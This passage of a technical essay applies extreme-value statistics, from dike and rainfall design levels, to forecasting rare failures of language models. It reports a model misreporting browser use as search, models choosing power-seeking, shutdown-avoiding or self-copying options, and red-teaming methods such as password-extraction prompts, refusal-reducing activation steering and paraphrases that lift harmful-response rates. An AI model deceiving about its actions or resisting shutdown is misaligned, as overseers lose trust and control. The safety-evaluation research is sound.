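The average waiting time has a different problem, because it depends on what happens after the system is retired. In Rootzén and Katz's invented dike example, the sea has a 5% chance of rising above 11.5 m between 2015 and 2064. The average wait for such a flood is 251 years if the upward trend continues indefinitely and 788 years if it stops in 2064, although the risk during the dike's life is 5% in both cases.

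### The design-life level with changing rates

The design-life level avoids these difficulties because it refers only to the years in service. Suppose that storms above the threshold $u$ arrive independently, at a rate of $\lambda_t$ in year $t$. A storm in that year exceeds a higher intensity $x$ with probability

$$S_t(x)=\left(1+\xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma_t}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The chance that no storm in year $t$ exceeds $x$ is $e^{-\lambda_tS_t(x)}$. Multiplying these chances over a life of $L$ years gives the chance of no exceedance at all:

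$$P(\text{none in }L\text{ years})=\exp\left\{-\sum_{t=1}^{L}\lambda_t S_t(x)\right\}.$$

If the maker accepts a probability $p$ of at least one exceedance, the sum has to equal $-\ln(1-p)$, which is about 0.051 for a 5% chance. When only the storm rate changes, $S_t(x)$ is the same every year and the equation has a direct solution:

$$x=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\sum\lambda_t}{-\ln(1-p)}\right)^{\xi}-1\right].$$

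The level depends only on the total number of expected storms, not on when they come. At four storms a year, the illustrative vehicle meets 40 in ten years, which gives a level of about 144 mm/h. If the rate rises steadily from four to eight a year over that period, the vehicle meets 60, and the level is about 153 mm/h. The table compares this rise with other changes to the inputs.

| Conditions during the ten years | 5% design-life level |
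|---|---|
| No change ($\lambda=4$, $\sigma=12$, $\xi=0.1$) | 144 mm/h |
| Storm rate rises steadily from 4 to 8 a year | 153 mm/h |
| Scale rises steadily from 12 to 15 mm/h | 159 mm/h |
| $\xi=0.2$ throughout | 197 mm/h |
| $\xi=0$ throughout | 110 mm/h |

Here, a 25% rise in the scale, which makes storms heavier, raises the level more than doubling the storm rate does. An error of 0.1 in the tail index $\xi$ matters more than either change, because it lowers the level by 34 mm/h or raises it by 54 mm/h. With 40 storms, the standard error of $\xi$ is 0.17, so for a maker with a short record the tail index is a bigger concern than the trend.

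The level also depends on the dates of service. If the storm rate keeps rising by the same amount each year, a vehicle that enters service ten years later meets 100 storms instead of 60, and its illustrative level is 166 mm/h. In the dike example, the 5% level is 11.5 m for 2015–2064 and 12.6 m for 2065–2114. A calculation that ignores the trend from 2015 onwards gives 10.9 m for both periods.

A single probability for the whole life can also obscure a much higher risk in the final few years. Rootzén and Katz estimate that the chance of the temperature in Fort Collins, Colorado, staying above 24°F (about −4°C) for an entire winter is negligible in 2021 but 2.1% in 2100. They therefore propose a variant that limits the risk in each year. For the dike, keeping each year's risk below 0.1% requires a height of 12.0 m.

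### Waves off France and rivers in Texas

*Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate* applies the lifetime calculation to offshore wind farms. In its model of monthly maximum wave heights, the location and scale vary smoothly with month and year, while $\xi$ stays constant. Multiplying the monthly probabilities over 30 years gives the distribution of the maximum wave height in a wind farm's life. The design level is the height that this maximum has a 74% chance of staying below, which is the same chance that a 100-year design level has over 30 years in a stationary climate. The published version follows *Integrating non-stationarity and uncertainty in design life levels* (Barbaux, Naveau and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the risk over the design period equal to that of existing practice and also allows for statistical uncertainty.

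For the western English Channel, the preprint of *Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate* gives a lifetime level of 7.4 m in the climate of 1985–2014, and 8.0 m under low greenhouse gas emissions or 8.2 m under high emissions in 2081–2100. The increase of 0.6 to 0.8 m is smaller than the disagreement between climate models, which reaches 3 m in the Channel. At a site in the eastern Channel, four of the eight models show little or no long-term change in the yearly return level, and another shows a rise under low emissions and a fall under high emissions. The published version extends the future period to 2071–2100 to match the length of the historical period.

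Cheng and colleagues instead assume stationarity and ask how the worst event grows with the length of the design life. When the distribution has a heavy tail, the median of the largest value grows roughly in proportion to the number of observations raised to the power $\xi$, so a design life five times as long multiplies that median by about $5^{\xi}$. They estimate $\xi$ from the slope of this relationship on logarithmic axes, using overlapping blocks of many lengths.

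For the Trinity River in Texas, 102 years of data give $\xi=0.65$. The highest flow in ten years has an even chance of exceeding about 6,600 m³/s. For 50 years, that level rises to about 18,800 m³/s, with a 95% interval of 14,300 to 24,700. Flood insurance claims in Texas have a much heavier tail, with $\xi=1.56$, so the largest daily payout grows from $1.0 billion over ten years to $12.4 billion over 50. For claims in Florida, the 50-year interval runs from $23 million to $31 billion. These intervals don't include the effect of a new dam, more housing or a changed climate, because the method assumes that conditions stay the same.

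### Whether to model the change at all

In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued that, because of climate change, water planners should no longer assume stationarity by default. The world was then spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, much of it meant to last for decades, and they did not accept that climate projections were too vague to use. Practice has changed slowly. According to the British government report *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding*, UK estimates of extreme rain, river flow, waves and storm surges all assume stationarity, and only mean sea level is routinely treated as non-stationary.

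Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, accept that conditions change but doubt that a trend fitted to past extremes improves the forecast. They reworked three published analyses of American rivers and added the confidence intervals. A trend model assumes that its trend will hold for the whole design life. When analysts infer the trend's form from the record alone, uncertainty about that form can cancel any gain in accuracy. Serinaldi and Kilsby would use a trend only where a well-defined mechanism explains it, and otherwise a stationary model with wide enough intervals. *Risks from dismissing stationarity* adds that trends are everywhere in long records but tend to reverse.

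Fitting a trend can add a large error, as the illustrative rainfall record shows. Suppose the maker has ten years of data with 40 storms and fits a constant percentage change per year to the storm rate. The standard error of that change is about 5.5 percentage points, so a real doubling over the decade (about 7% a year) would be statistically significant only about a quarter of the time. If there is no real trend and the maker extends the fitted one through the next ten years, 95% of the resulting design-life levels lie between roughly 119 and 171 mm/h, even with $\sigma$ and $\xi$ known exactly. Without a trend in the model, the range is 136 to 151 mm/h. By comparison, ignoring a real rise from four to eight storms a year makes the level only 10 mm/h too low.

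With 40 years of storms at the same rate, the standard error of the yearly change falls to about 0.7 percentage points. The past trend is then easy to estimate, but it may still stop or reverse.

*Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies* compares stationary and nonstationary models on 1,250 American river records. The researchers fitted the models to the first half of each record and tested their predictions on the second half. Stationary models did best overall, and extending the fitted trend was rarely the best choice. A third method, the updated stationary model, used the trend only to estimate conditions at the end of the first half, then held them constant. It was strongly preferable on rivers where people had physically altered the catchment. However, Envirotec's *Nonstationary models help better predict floods, says group* (2023) reports a method that allows for changing climate,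 river regulation and land cover, which its developers consider more reliable than conventional methods.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Milly and colleagues had a physical reason to expect change, and Serinaldi and Kilsby would accept a trend that has such a reason. The river test is evidence for updating the forecast after a known change and against projecting the same change forward. This is useful to AI developers, who often know when a change happened, such as the release of a new feature, but have no reason to expect another of the same size each year.

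### How an AI system's conditions change

Some changes in a system's conditions come from the world around it rather than from its developer. The climate warms, a city replaces its street lights, or an election changes what people ask a chatbot. The developer can often measure such changes without using the system, as a weather service measures rain. If the record is long and the mechanism is clear, a trend model may help.

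Expansion to new places or users can change conditions suddenly. A vehicle that moves from Phoenix to Seattle faces Seattle's rain on its first day, and a trend fitted in Phoenix won't predict it. Records from the new city, or from similar places, are far more useful. *Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall* (2025) tests this kind of transfer on the western Gulf Coast of the United States. The researchers left out a fifth of the weather stations at a time and estimated the 100-year rainfall levels there from the remaining stations. The estimates were generally close to those from the full data. However, stations on one coast have similar weather, so this is better evidence for transfer to a nearby town than to another continent.

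Finally, the system can change its own conditions. For example, a chatbot that handles long conversations well can attract longer ones. Similarly, if an operator keeps its fleet on the road during storm warnings because the cameras have improved, the vehicles will meet heavier rain than any earlier model did, even though the weather is the same. The old record does not include these changes because it predates the improvements that cause them. A developer can estimate them only by releasing the system to a few users first or by assuming a range of user responses.

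### Deployment simulation at OpenAI

OpenAI has measured how much changing inputs matter from one language model to the next. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an existing model, removed a reply and had a new model write its own. An automated grader checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and lying about the use of tools. The share of bad replies was the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to users' conversations with the new model. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, held between August 2025 and March 2026.

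According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

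As with the rivers, assuming no change was hard to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate did in 11 of the 20 categories, and it was not significantly better overall. But it came closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The researchers then separated the errors caused by new inputs from those caused by an unrealistic test environment. To measure the environment's effect, they ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the results with the replies users had received. The inputs were of the same kind, so the differences came mainly from the environment, such as tools that behaved differently in the test. To measure the effect of new inputs, they ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from the deployment of its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and compared the results with those from its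 own conversations. Only the inputs differed in this comparison. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

That shift is modest, but it applies to two successive versions of one chat product. The data excluded business customers, programmers who use the model through their own software, and conversations with attached files. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in a model's capabilities. Older inputs made the forecasts worse. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent OpenAI data.

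Rates also changed while a model was deployed. In the median category, they varied more within one deployment than between successive ones, but in the categories with the largest variation, they varied more between deployments. Some of the change within deployments may have come from OpenAI changing the model's standing instructions. Williams and colleagues suggest forecasting from the most recent conversations, which is similar to the updated stationary model that worked on altered rivers.

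The method counts failures and does not extrapolate, so it is of little use for very rare ones. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. The factor of 2.5 therefore describes fairly common failures, and nobody knows whether the far tail shifts by more or less. If exceedances in the illustrative rainfall example were 2.5 times as frequent, with the same scale and tail index, the design-life level would rise from 144 to 166 mm/h.

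### Kinds of condition missing from the record

Trend models assume that future extremes will be of the same kinds as past ones. Suppose one trip in 10,000 takes a vehicle through wildfire smoke. The chance that 1,000 test trips include no smoke is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. Over a million trips after release, the fleet would meet smoke about 100 times on average. No choice of threshold or estimator will help if the test record contains no smoke to extrapolate from.

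If the maker has thought of smoke, a record without it still limits how common smoke can be. At 95% confidence, van Dantzig's upper bound on an event's frequency is about $3/n$ after $n$ trips without the event, so a thousand trips without smoke are compatible with smoke on up to about three trips in 1,000. The bound does not cover how badly the cameras would see through smoke.

Searching for unforeseen kinds of failure takes more data than checking for a known one. Williams and colleagues examined about 700,000 replies from GPT-5.4 for new types of misbehaviour and found none above their detection limit of one in 35,000. For one type named in advance, the $3/n$ bound would be about one in 230,000. Their limit was higher because they assumed that they would reliably detect a new type only after ten appearances, and because they allowed for up to ten new types.

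The number of unfamiliar conditions that appeared just once in testing helps indicate how many are still missing. If 50 unusual conditions each occur on one trip in 10,000, about five of them will turn up in 1,000 test trips, nearly all only once, and 45 will remain unseen. I. J. Good published a method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, that estimates the chance of meeting a new condition on the next trip by dividing the number of conditions seen exactly once by the number of trips. Here the estimate is about 4.5 in 1,000, which matches the combined chance of the 45 unseen conditions at one in 10,000 each. A developer can make the same calculation for topics or languages in a chatbot's test queries, but it doesn't measure how severe the missing conditions are.

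Sometimes a rare kind of condition is in the record but too scarce to affect the fit. Statisticians call a record with several kinds of event a mixed population, and the rainfall at Maiquetía in Venezuela was probably one. If the kinds occur independently, their rates add:

$$\text{rate above }x=\lambda_A S_A(x)+\lambda_B S_B(x).$$

Suppose rainfall from ordinary storms exceeds 30 mm/h four times a year, by exponentially distributed amounts averaging 12 mm/h. The remains of a tropical cyclone arrive once in 20 years and also exceed 30 mm/h by exponentially distributed amounts, but these average 40 mm/h. Ordinary storms then exceed 144 mm/h about once in 3,300 years, and cyclones do so about once in 350. Cyclones account for about 1% of the exceedances of 30 mm/h but about 90% of those above 144 mm/h.

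A ten-year record has a 61% chance of containing no cyclone. A maker who fits only the ordinary storms gets a 5% design-life level of 110 mm/h, but the correct level for ordinary storms and cyclones together is about 130 mm/h. The maker would do better to estimate each kind of storm separately, using records from other places for the rare ones.

### Extremes that arrive together

Even when the record contains every kind of condition and nothing changes, extremes may come in clusters. For many stationary series, the largest of $n$ observations satisfies

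$$P(M_n\le x)\approx F(x)^{\theta n},$$

where $F(x)$ is the probability that one observation is at most $x$ and $\theta$ is the extremal index. As far as the maximum is concerned, $n$ dependent observations count as $\theta n$ independent ones. A simple way to estimate $\theta$ is to divide the number of clusters by the number of exceedances. If 12 exceedances came in three bursts, for example, the estimate is 0.25. The answer depends on how long a quiet spell has to be before the analyst starts a new cluster.

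Cheng and colleagues estimate $\theta$ at about 0.05 for daily flow in the Trinity River, so high water there lasts about 20 days on average. For flood insurance claims in Texas and Florida, $\theta$ is 0.31, so clusters of high claims last about three days. Suppose the river passes some level on one day in 1,000 in the long run. If the days were independent, the chance of passing it at least once in 1,000 days would be 63%. With $\theta=0.05$, the chance is about 5%, but once the water is that high, it stays there for about 20 days. An analyst who ignores the clustering overestimates how often extreme conditions start and underestimates how long they last.

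Clustering also reduces the information in a record. After a major news event, thousands of people may ask a chatbot nearly the same question on the same day. If 1,000 exceedances come in clusters of 20 near-copies, they carry about as much information as 50 independent ones. The standard error of $\xi$ is then about 0.16 instead of 0.035.

Extremes can cluster across a fleet's vehicles as well as over time. If 200 of the illustrative vehicles work in one small city, every storm hits all of them, so the fleet meets the same 40 storms as a single vehicle. The level that the worst-hit vehicle has a 5% chance of exceeding in ten years is still 144 mm/h. If the 200 vehicles work in unrelated climates with the same rainfall distribution, they meet 8,000 separate storms, and that level rises to about 307 mm/h. For ten unrelated cities with 20 vehicles each, it is about 204 mm/h. The 307 mm/h figure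 is a very long extrapolation, and would be about 173 mm/h with $\xi=0$.

On average, the fleet has about ten vehicle encounters with rain above 144 mm/h in ten years, whether it operates in one city or across 200 unrelated climates. Across unrelated climates, the encounters are spread over the decade and each involves one vehicle. In one city, there is a 95% chance of no encounters and a 5% chance that the whole fleet loses its cameras in the same storm, when there may be no vehicles left to take over.

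## Forecasting the worst inputs to language models

The developer of a language model can also extrapolate from near-failures, which are much easier to measure than near-collisions. Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query may get 999 refusals and one harmful answer. A single test would almost certainly miss the harmful answer. Jones and colleagues instead measure, for each query they test, the probability $p$ that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. They then forecast the highest $p$ among many more queries than they tested.

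### From probabilities to a straight line

The developer starts by estimating $p$ for each of $m$ evaluation queries. They can sample many responses to each query and calculate the share that show the behaviour. Alternatively, they can pick one harmful sentence in advance and calculate the probability that the model would write exactly that sentence, which takes less compute because it needs only a single pass through the model.

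The next step converts each probability into a risk score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p).$$

A probability of one in a million has a score of about −2.6, 1% has −1.5, 50% has 0.4 and 99% has 4.6. The scale has no upper limit, so a line extended along it cannot give a probability above 1.

The developer then ranks the scores. The highest counts as the score that one query in $m+1$ exceeds, the second highest as the score that two in $m+1$ exceed, and so on. If $S$ is the share of queries that exceed a score, least squares fits a line to the ten highest scores:

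$$\log S=a\psi+b.$$

The slope $a$ is negative, because higher scores are rarer. Setting $S=1/n$ and solving for the score gives the level that one query in $n$ exceeds:

$$Q(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.$$

Converting back, the forecast probability is $\exp(-e^{-Q(n)})$.

Suppose the fitted line for 1,000 evaluation queries passes through −2.0 at one query in 100 and −1.5 at one in 1,000. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.0006 and 0.011. These two points give $a\approx-4.61$ and $b\approx-13.8$, so the score rises by 0.5 with every tenfold increase in queries. It reaches −1.0 at one query in 10,000 and −0.5 at one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would therefore produce the behaviour with a probability $p$ of about 0.19, compared with 0.011 for the worst evaluation query.

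The same line answers two other questions. A developer may want to know how common the queries with $p$ above 0.5 are. That probability has a score of 0.37, which the illustrative line reaches at about one query in 5.4 million. The developer may also want the chance of at least one bad response when each of $n$ queries gets a single answer:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

This can be high even when every individual $p$ is low.

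### Why the line might be straight

A straight line on this plot corresponds to an exponential tail, with a tail index $\xi$ of zero. The limit theorems also allow positive and negative values, so they do not by themselves justify assuming zero. Jones and colleagues support the assumption by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a language model's average error falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation used. Searching through more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation, so the worst score might follow a similar line. This argument is only suggestive, and the case for the method depends mainly on how well it forecasts.

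Ten scores are too few to check whether the tail index $\xi$ is zero. The table varies only $\xi$, while holding fixed the illustrative score of −2.0 at one query in 100 and the rate at which scores rise at that point.

| Tail index $\xi$ | $p$ at one query in 1,000 | $p$ at one query in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.19 |
| −0.2 | 0.007 | 0.04 |

With ten exceedances, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.3, so an evaluation's 1,000 queries are too few to distinguish these three tails. In the last row, the tail has an upper limit at a $p$ of about 0.08. In the first row, the worst of 100,000 queries would usually succeed.

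### Tests on Claude models

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. In most of the experiments, $p$ was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence.

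To simulate a deployment, the researchers randomly split the queries into an evaluation set of 100 to 1,000 and a deployment set of 10,000 to 90,000. They made a forecast from the evaluation set and compared it with the highest $p$ in the deployment set. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the evaluation scores, equivalent to a log-normal distribution for $-\log p$. This fit depends mostly on typical queries, while the straight line uses only the ten highest scores.

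The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest $p$ for the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with $p$ for a key word above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of the sentence appearing at least once | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest $p$ of choosing a misaligned action | 0.06 | 0.12 |

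For the highest $p$, 72% of the straight-line forecasts across all evaluation and deployment sizes were within a factor of ten of the truth. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the share was 86%. Across all sizes, 34% of the straight-line forecasts were too low, compared with 72% of the log-normal ones. Forecasting too high is usually safer than forecasting too low.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer who makes a single forecast cannot know which group it belongs to. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the average error fell to between 1.2 and 1.5, depending on the deployment size. There are also fewer independent tests than the number of settings suggests. For deployments of 50,000 or more, 100,000 queries provide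 only one split per substance and model.

The probability of one fixed sentence leaves out other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers therefore sampled 100 to 500 responses to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. The average error was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the deployment maximum would equal the evaluation maximum. When the highest $p$ was below 0.5 in evaluation but above it in deployment, the forecast predicted the crossing 75% of the time. This figure covers only real crossings, so it doesn't measure how often the method raises false alarms. The largest deployment in this experiment had 10,000 queries.

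The misaligned actions in the last row of the table come from multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying oneself elsewhere. The researchers varied the standing instructions that tell the model what kind of assistant to be, and forecast which of them would make it pick the bad option. The errors were small, but this was partly because the model often chose that option with substantial probability even in the evaluation. Where the evaluation maximum was below 0.5, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the log-normal fit. When they averaged over random sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. Answers to invented multiple-choice questions may also be poor predictors of what a model would do when it can act freely.

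The forecasts also helped to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attack queries. Following them led to the better use of a fixed budget 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the figure rose to 79%.

None of these tests changed the kind of query between evaluation and deployment, or let an attacker adapt to the model. They also covered far fewer queries than real deployments do. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation on the logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, while going to 90,000 spans about two, so any bend in the tail could grow over about three times the distance on that plot.

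### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum worked out where the forecast's errors come from. If $Y$ is the highest score in a deployment of $n$ queries, then

$$Q(n)-Y=T+C-G+\text{remainder}.$$

$T$ is noise from the ranking, $C$ comes from curvature in the tail, and $G$ comes from kinds of input that the evaluation missed. The remainder is small for tails close to exponential, but it can be as large as the noise when the tail is clearly heavy or has an upper limit.

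The noise arises because nobody knows how rare the highest evaluation score is. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 event, but by chance it may be much rarer or much more common. There is about a 10% chance that fewer than one query in 10,000 would exceed it, and a 5% chance that more than one in 334 would. The noise has the same distribution for every model, apart from a factor that depends on how fast the model's scores rise. With ten fitted scores, the noise makes the forecast too high on average. In the illustrative example, a forecast for 10,000 queries would be about 0.17 too high on the score scale. This bias may partly explain why only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low. A different rule for assigning frequencies to the ranked scores removes the bias but not the random variation.

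Curvature is the problem in the table of tail indices. The forecast is too high if the scores rise more slowly than a straight line as queries become rarer, and too low if they rise faster. Unlike the noise, the curvature depends on the model.

Kinds of input missing from the evaluation always lower the forecast, because the line then describes only the kinds that were included. An overall comparison of the evaluation and deployment prompts might not reveal the problem. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures of distance and still differ by any amount at the extreme. In their example, a new kind of input makes up two of every $n$ inputs. It barely changes the overall distribution, but a deployment of size $n$ contains two such inputs on average.

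### Real users' prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on prompts that nobody designed for the purpose. They took 85,601 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, using only those its moderation data marks as toxic. The risk score measured the probability that the model's response begins with an offensive word. They tested eleven unmodified models: six Qwen3 models from Alibaba and five Gemma 3 models from Google, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

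With 44 evaluation prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest below the truth, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The forecasts were not consistently better or worse for larger models. Among the Gemma models, the factor was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

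The ten highest of 44 scores are almost a quarter of the data, too large a share to represent the tail well, but larger evaluation sets do not always give better forecasts. In a separate analysis of WildChat, Schwarzer and Niekum used evaluation sets of up to 25,000 prompts and deployments ten times as large. For offensive first words, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. It was also too high with 5,000 prompts for three other scores, including the length of the response and a rating of its toxicity. They suspect that several of these scores approach an upper limit and that the line extends past it, but their checks were inconclusive. A fixed correction factor would not work, because the direction of the error depends on the score and the size of the evaluation set.

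### Training a model to fail predictably

A method can forecast a model's scores on rare prompts from its scores on common ones only if the two are related. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to make these forecasts more accurate. They repeatedly divide a large set of inputs into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set, use the model's scores on the first to forecast its scores on the second, and adjust the model to reduce the error. A second term in the training objective discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

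A model could make the forecast accurate by becoming more dangerous, because raising the evaluation scores raises a forecast that was too low. To discourage this, the method normally uses only adjustments that would lower a score. In a test without this restriction, the average squared error of the forecast fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of the unwanted behaviour rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5.

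In the main language-model experiment, the model's instructions contain a secret password and forbid the model to reveal it. The rare inputs are prompts that an algorithm optimised to extract the password. They make up 0.32% of all prompts, so an evaluation set of 44 usually contains none, while a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one. The researchers trained the smallest Qwen3 model on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others. They measured the error in orders of magnitude of probability and squared it.

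Training for forecastability reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, which took the typical error in the forecast probability from a factor of about 57 to less than 2. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk scores, and a statistical correction of the original forecasts each reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. The model trained for forecastability answered 14 to 16 of 16 ordinary prompts normally, depending on the run, compared with zero to nine for the model with ordinary safety training.

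A second experiment used an agent that had to cross a grid without stepping into traps. Maps with traps were rare, and the risk score was how far the agent fell short of the best possible result. Forecastability training reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14, while training the agent only to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15. When the researchers added a statistical correction, the factors rose to 52 for forecastability training and 26 for performance training. A developer should therefore try ordinary safety training first and check whether it makes the forecast accurate enough.

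The first training runs on WildChat prompts failed because the penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour applied to a different word position from the risk score. The forecasts improved by average factors of between about 5 and 326, depending on model size, but the models stopped giving usable replies and produced mostly asterisks. The forecasts improved because replies that began with asterisks could not begin with an offensive word. Ordinary safety training with the same penalty caused the same collapse. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for their method.

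They then developed a gentler version that lets lowered scores rise back towards their original values and stops the training from squeezing all the scores together. This reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 for the passwords and 3.2 on WildChat, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts. The models gave normal replies to 79 of 80 ordinary prompts. Most scores fell, but in every held-out WildChat set the probability of an offensive first word rose for at least one prompt, in the worst case about tenfold.

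The collapse is an extreme case of the general risk that training against a score will improve the score without making the model safer. The password score measures only the first word of the reply, so a trained model could have learned to reveal the password later. To check this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original model revealed the password in 388 replies, including 170 where it appeared only after the first word. Neither trained version revealed it in any. At 95% confidence, each trained version could still leak the password in up to about one reply in 2,700 for the mix of prompts tested, assuming the replies are independent.

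Forecastability training also needs risk scores for deployment-sized sets of inputs, which the forecast is meant to make unnecessary. This training makes most sense for a developer who will need many later forecasts from small evaluations. All the trained models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the new inputs were all of kinds included in training.

### Making rare failures common, then correcting for it

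Importance sampling avoids extrapolation by producing the failures themselves. The developer samples from an altered distribution in which failures are common, and gives each sample a weight that corrects for the alteration. If the target model writes response $x$ with probability $P(x)$ and an altered model writes it with probability $R(x)$, the estimate from $k$ responses of the altered model is

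$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{R(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the target model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give each harmful response, so it gives one once in ten attempts. Among 500 responses from the altered model, about 50 are harmful. Each has a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate of the target model's rate is $50/(500\times1{,}000)$, or one in 10,000. If the 500 responses came from the target model itself, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

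Angell, Singhal and colleagues use this approach in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the target model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. To keep the altered model's responses close to the target's, they can mix the two models' predictions or switch back to the target after the first few words. In tests on 313 harmful requests, their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses.

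Direct sampling shows that testing each request once isn't enough. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave its most likely response to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced something harmful. When it gave 10,000 random responses to each, 74% of the requests produced something harmful at least once.

The method needs access to the model's weights, and the altered model must be able to produce every kind of harmful response that the target can. If the target has two ways of failing and the altered model almost never fails in one of them, most samples will miss it and the estimate will usually be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum prefer to extrapolate because producing many severe failures may itself be dangerous, for instance if the model can act on real computer systems.

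Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording of a query. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 8 million to 28%. An accurate $p$ for one query is therefore a poor guide to deployment, where users will phrase the same request in many ways.

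To forecast across queries, the researchers randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to an evaluation set and 70% to a deployment set. Estimates from the evaluation set gave a good approximation of the chance that the worst deployment query would exceed various levels. This was an easy test because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and nearly every deployment prompt had several paraphrases of the same request in the evaluation set.

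Even so, the two methods complement each other. Importance sampling can supply the values of $p$ to which Jones and colleagues fit their line, and it covers harmful responses in general rather than one fixed sentence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes the same combination with a different estimator. Better values of $p$ would make the points on the plot more accurate, but they would not fix curvature or missing kinds of query.

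In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also study rare responses, but they use a random search that moves step by step towards responses with an unusual property. They test it on the readability of stories written by a small model, so their experiments demonstrate the technique but don't measure a safety risk.

Importance sampling can also change how often different inputs are sampled. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimate how often a model's most likely next word or word piece is a particular rare one, given prompts from a precisely defined distribution. They sample more of the prompts likely to produce that output, then reweight them. Reweighting requires each prompt's probability under the original distribution. A developer can calculate this for an artificial distribution, but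 nobody knows the exact probability that a real user will type a given prompt.

### Climbing towards the tail in stages

Sequential simulation reaches rare failures through a series of more common events. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply it in a method called RareTrap, which requires only sending prompts and reading replies. They looked for replies of at least 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and replies that repeat themselves endlessly, both of which waste computing power.

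RareTrap draws random numbers and uses a small surrogate model to turn them into prompts. It sends 1,000 of these prompts to the target model and keeps the 10% with the longest replies. It then makes small random changes to those prompts to produce a new set of 1,000, all with replies at least as long as the shortest one kept. It repeats the selection and changes until enough replies reach the target length. To get the probability of a reply that long, it multiplies together the shares kept in each round and the share of the final set that reaches the target length.

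For Qwen3-14B, with Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, 10% of the first replies exceeded 330 tokens, and 10% of the next set exceeded 562. In the last set, 39% reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of a reply that long is therefore $0.1\times0.1\times0.39$, or about 0.4%. The estimate used 2,800 prompts in total.

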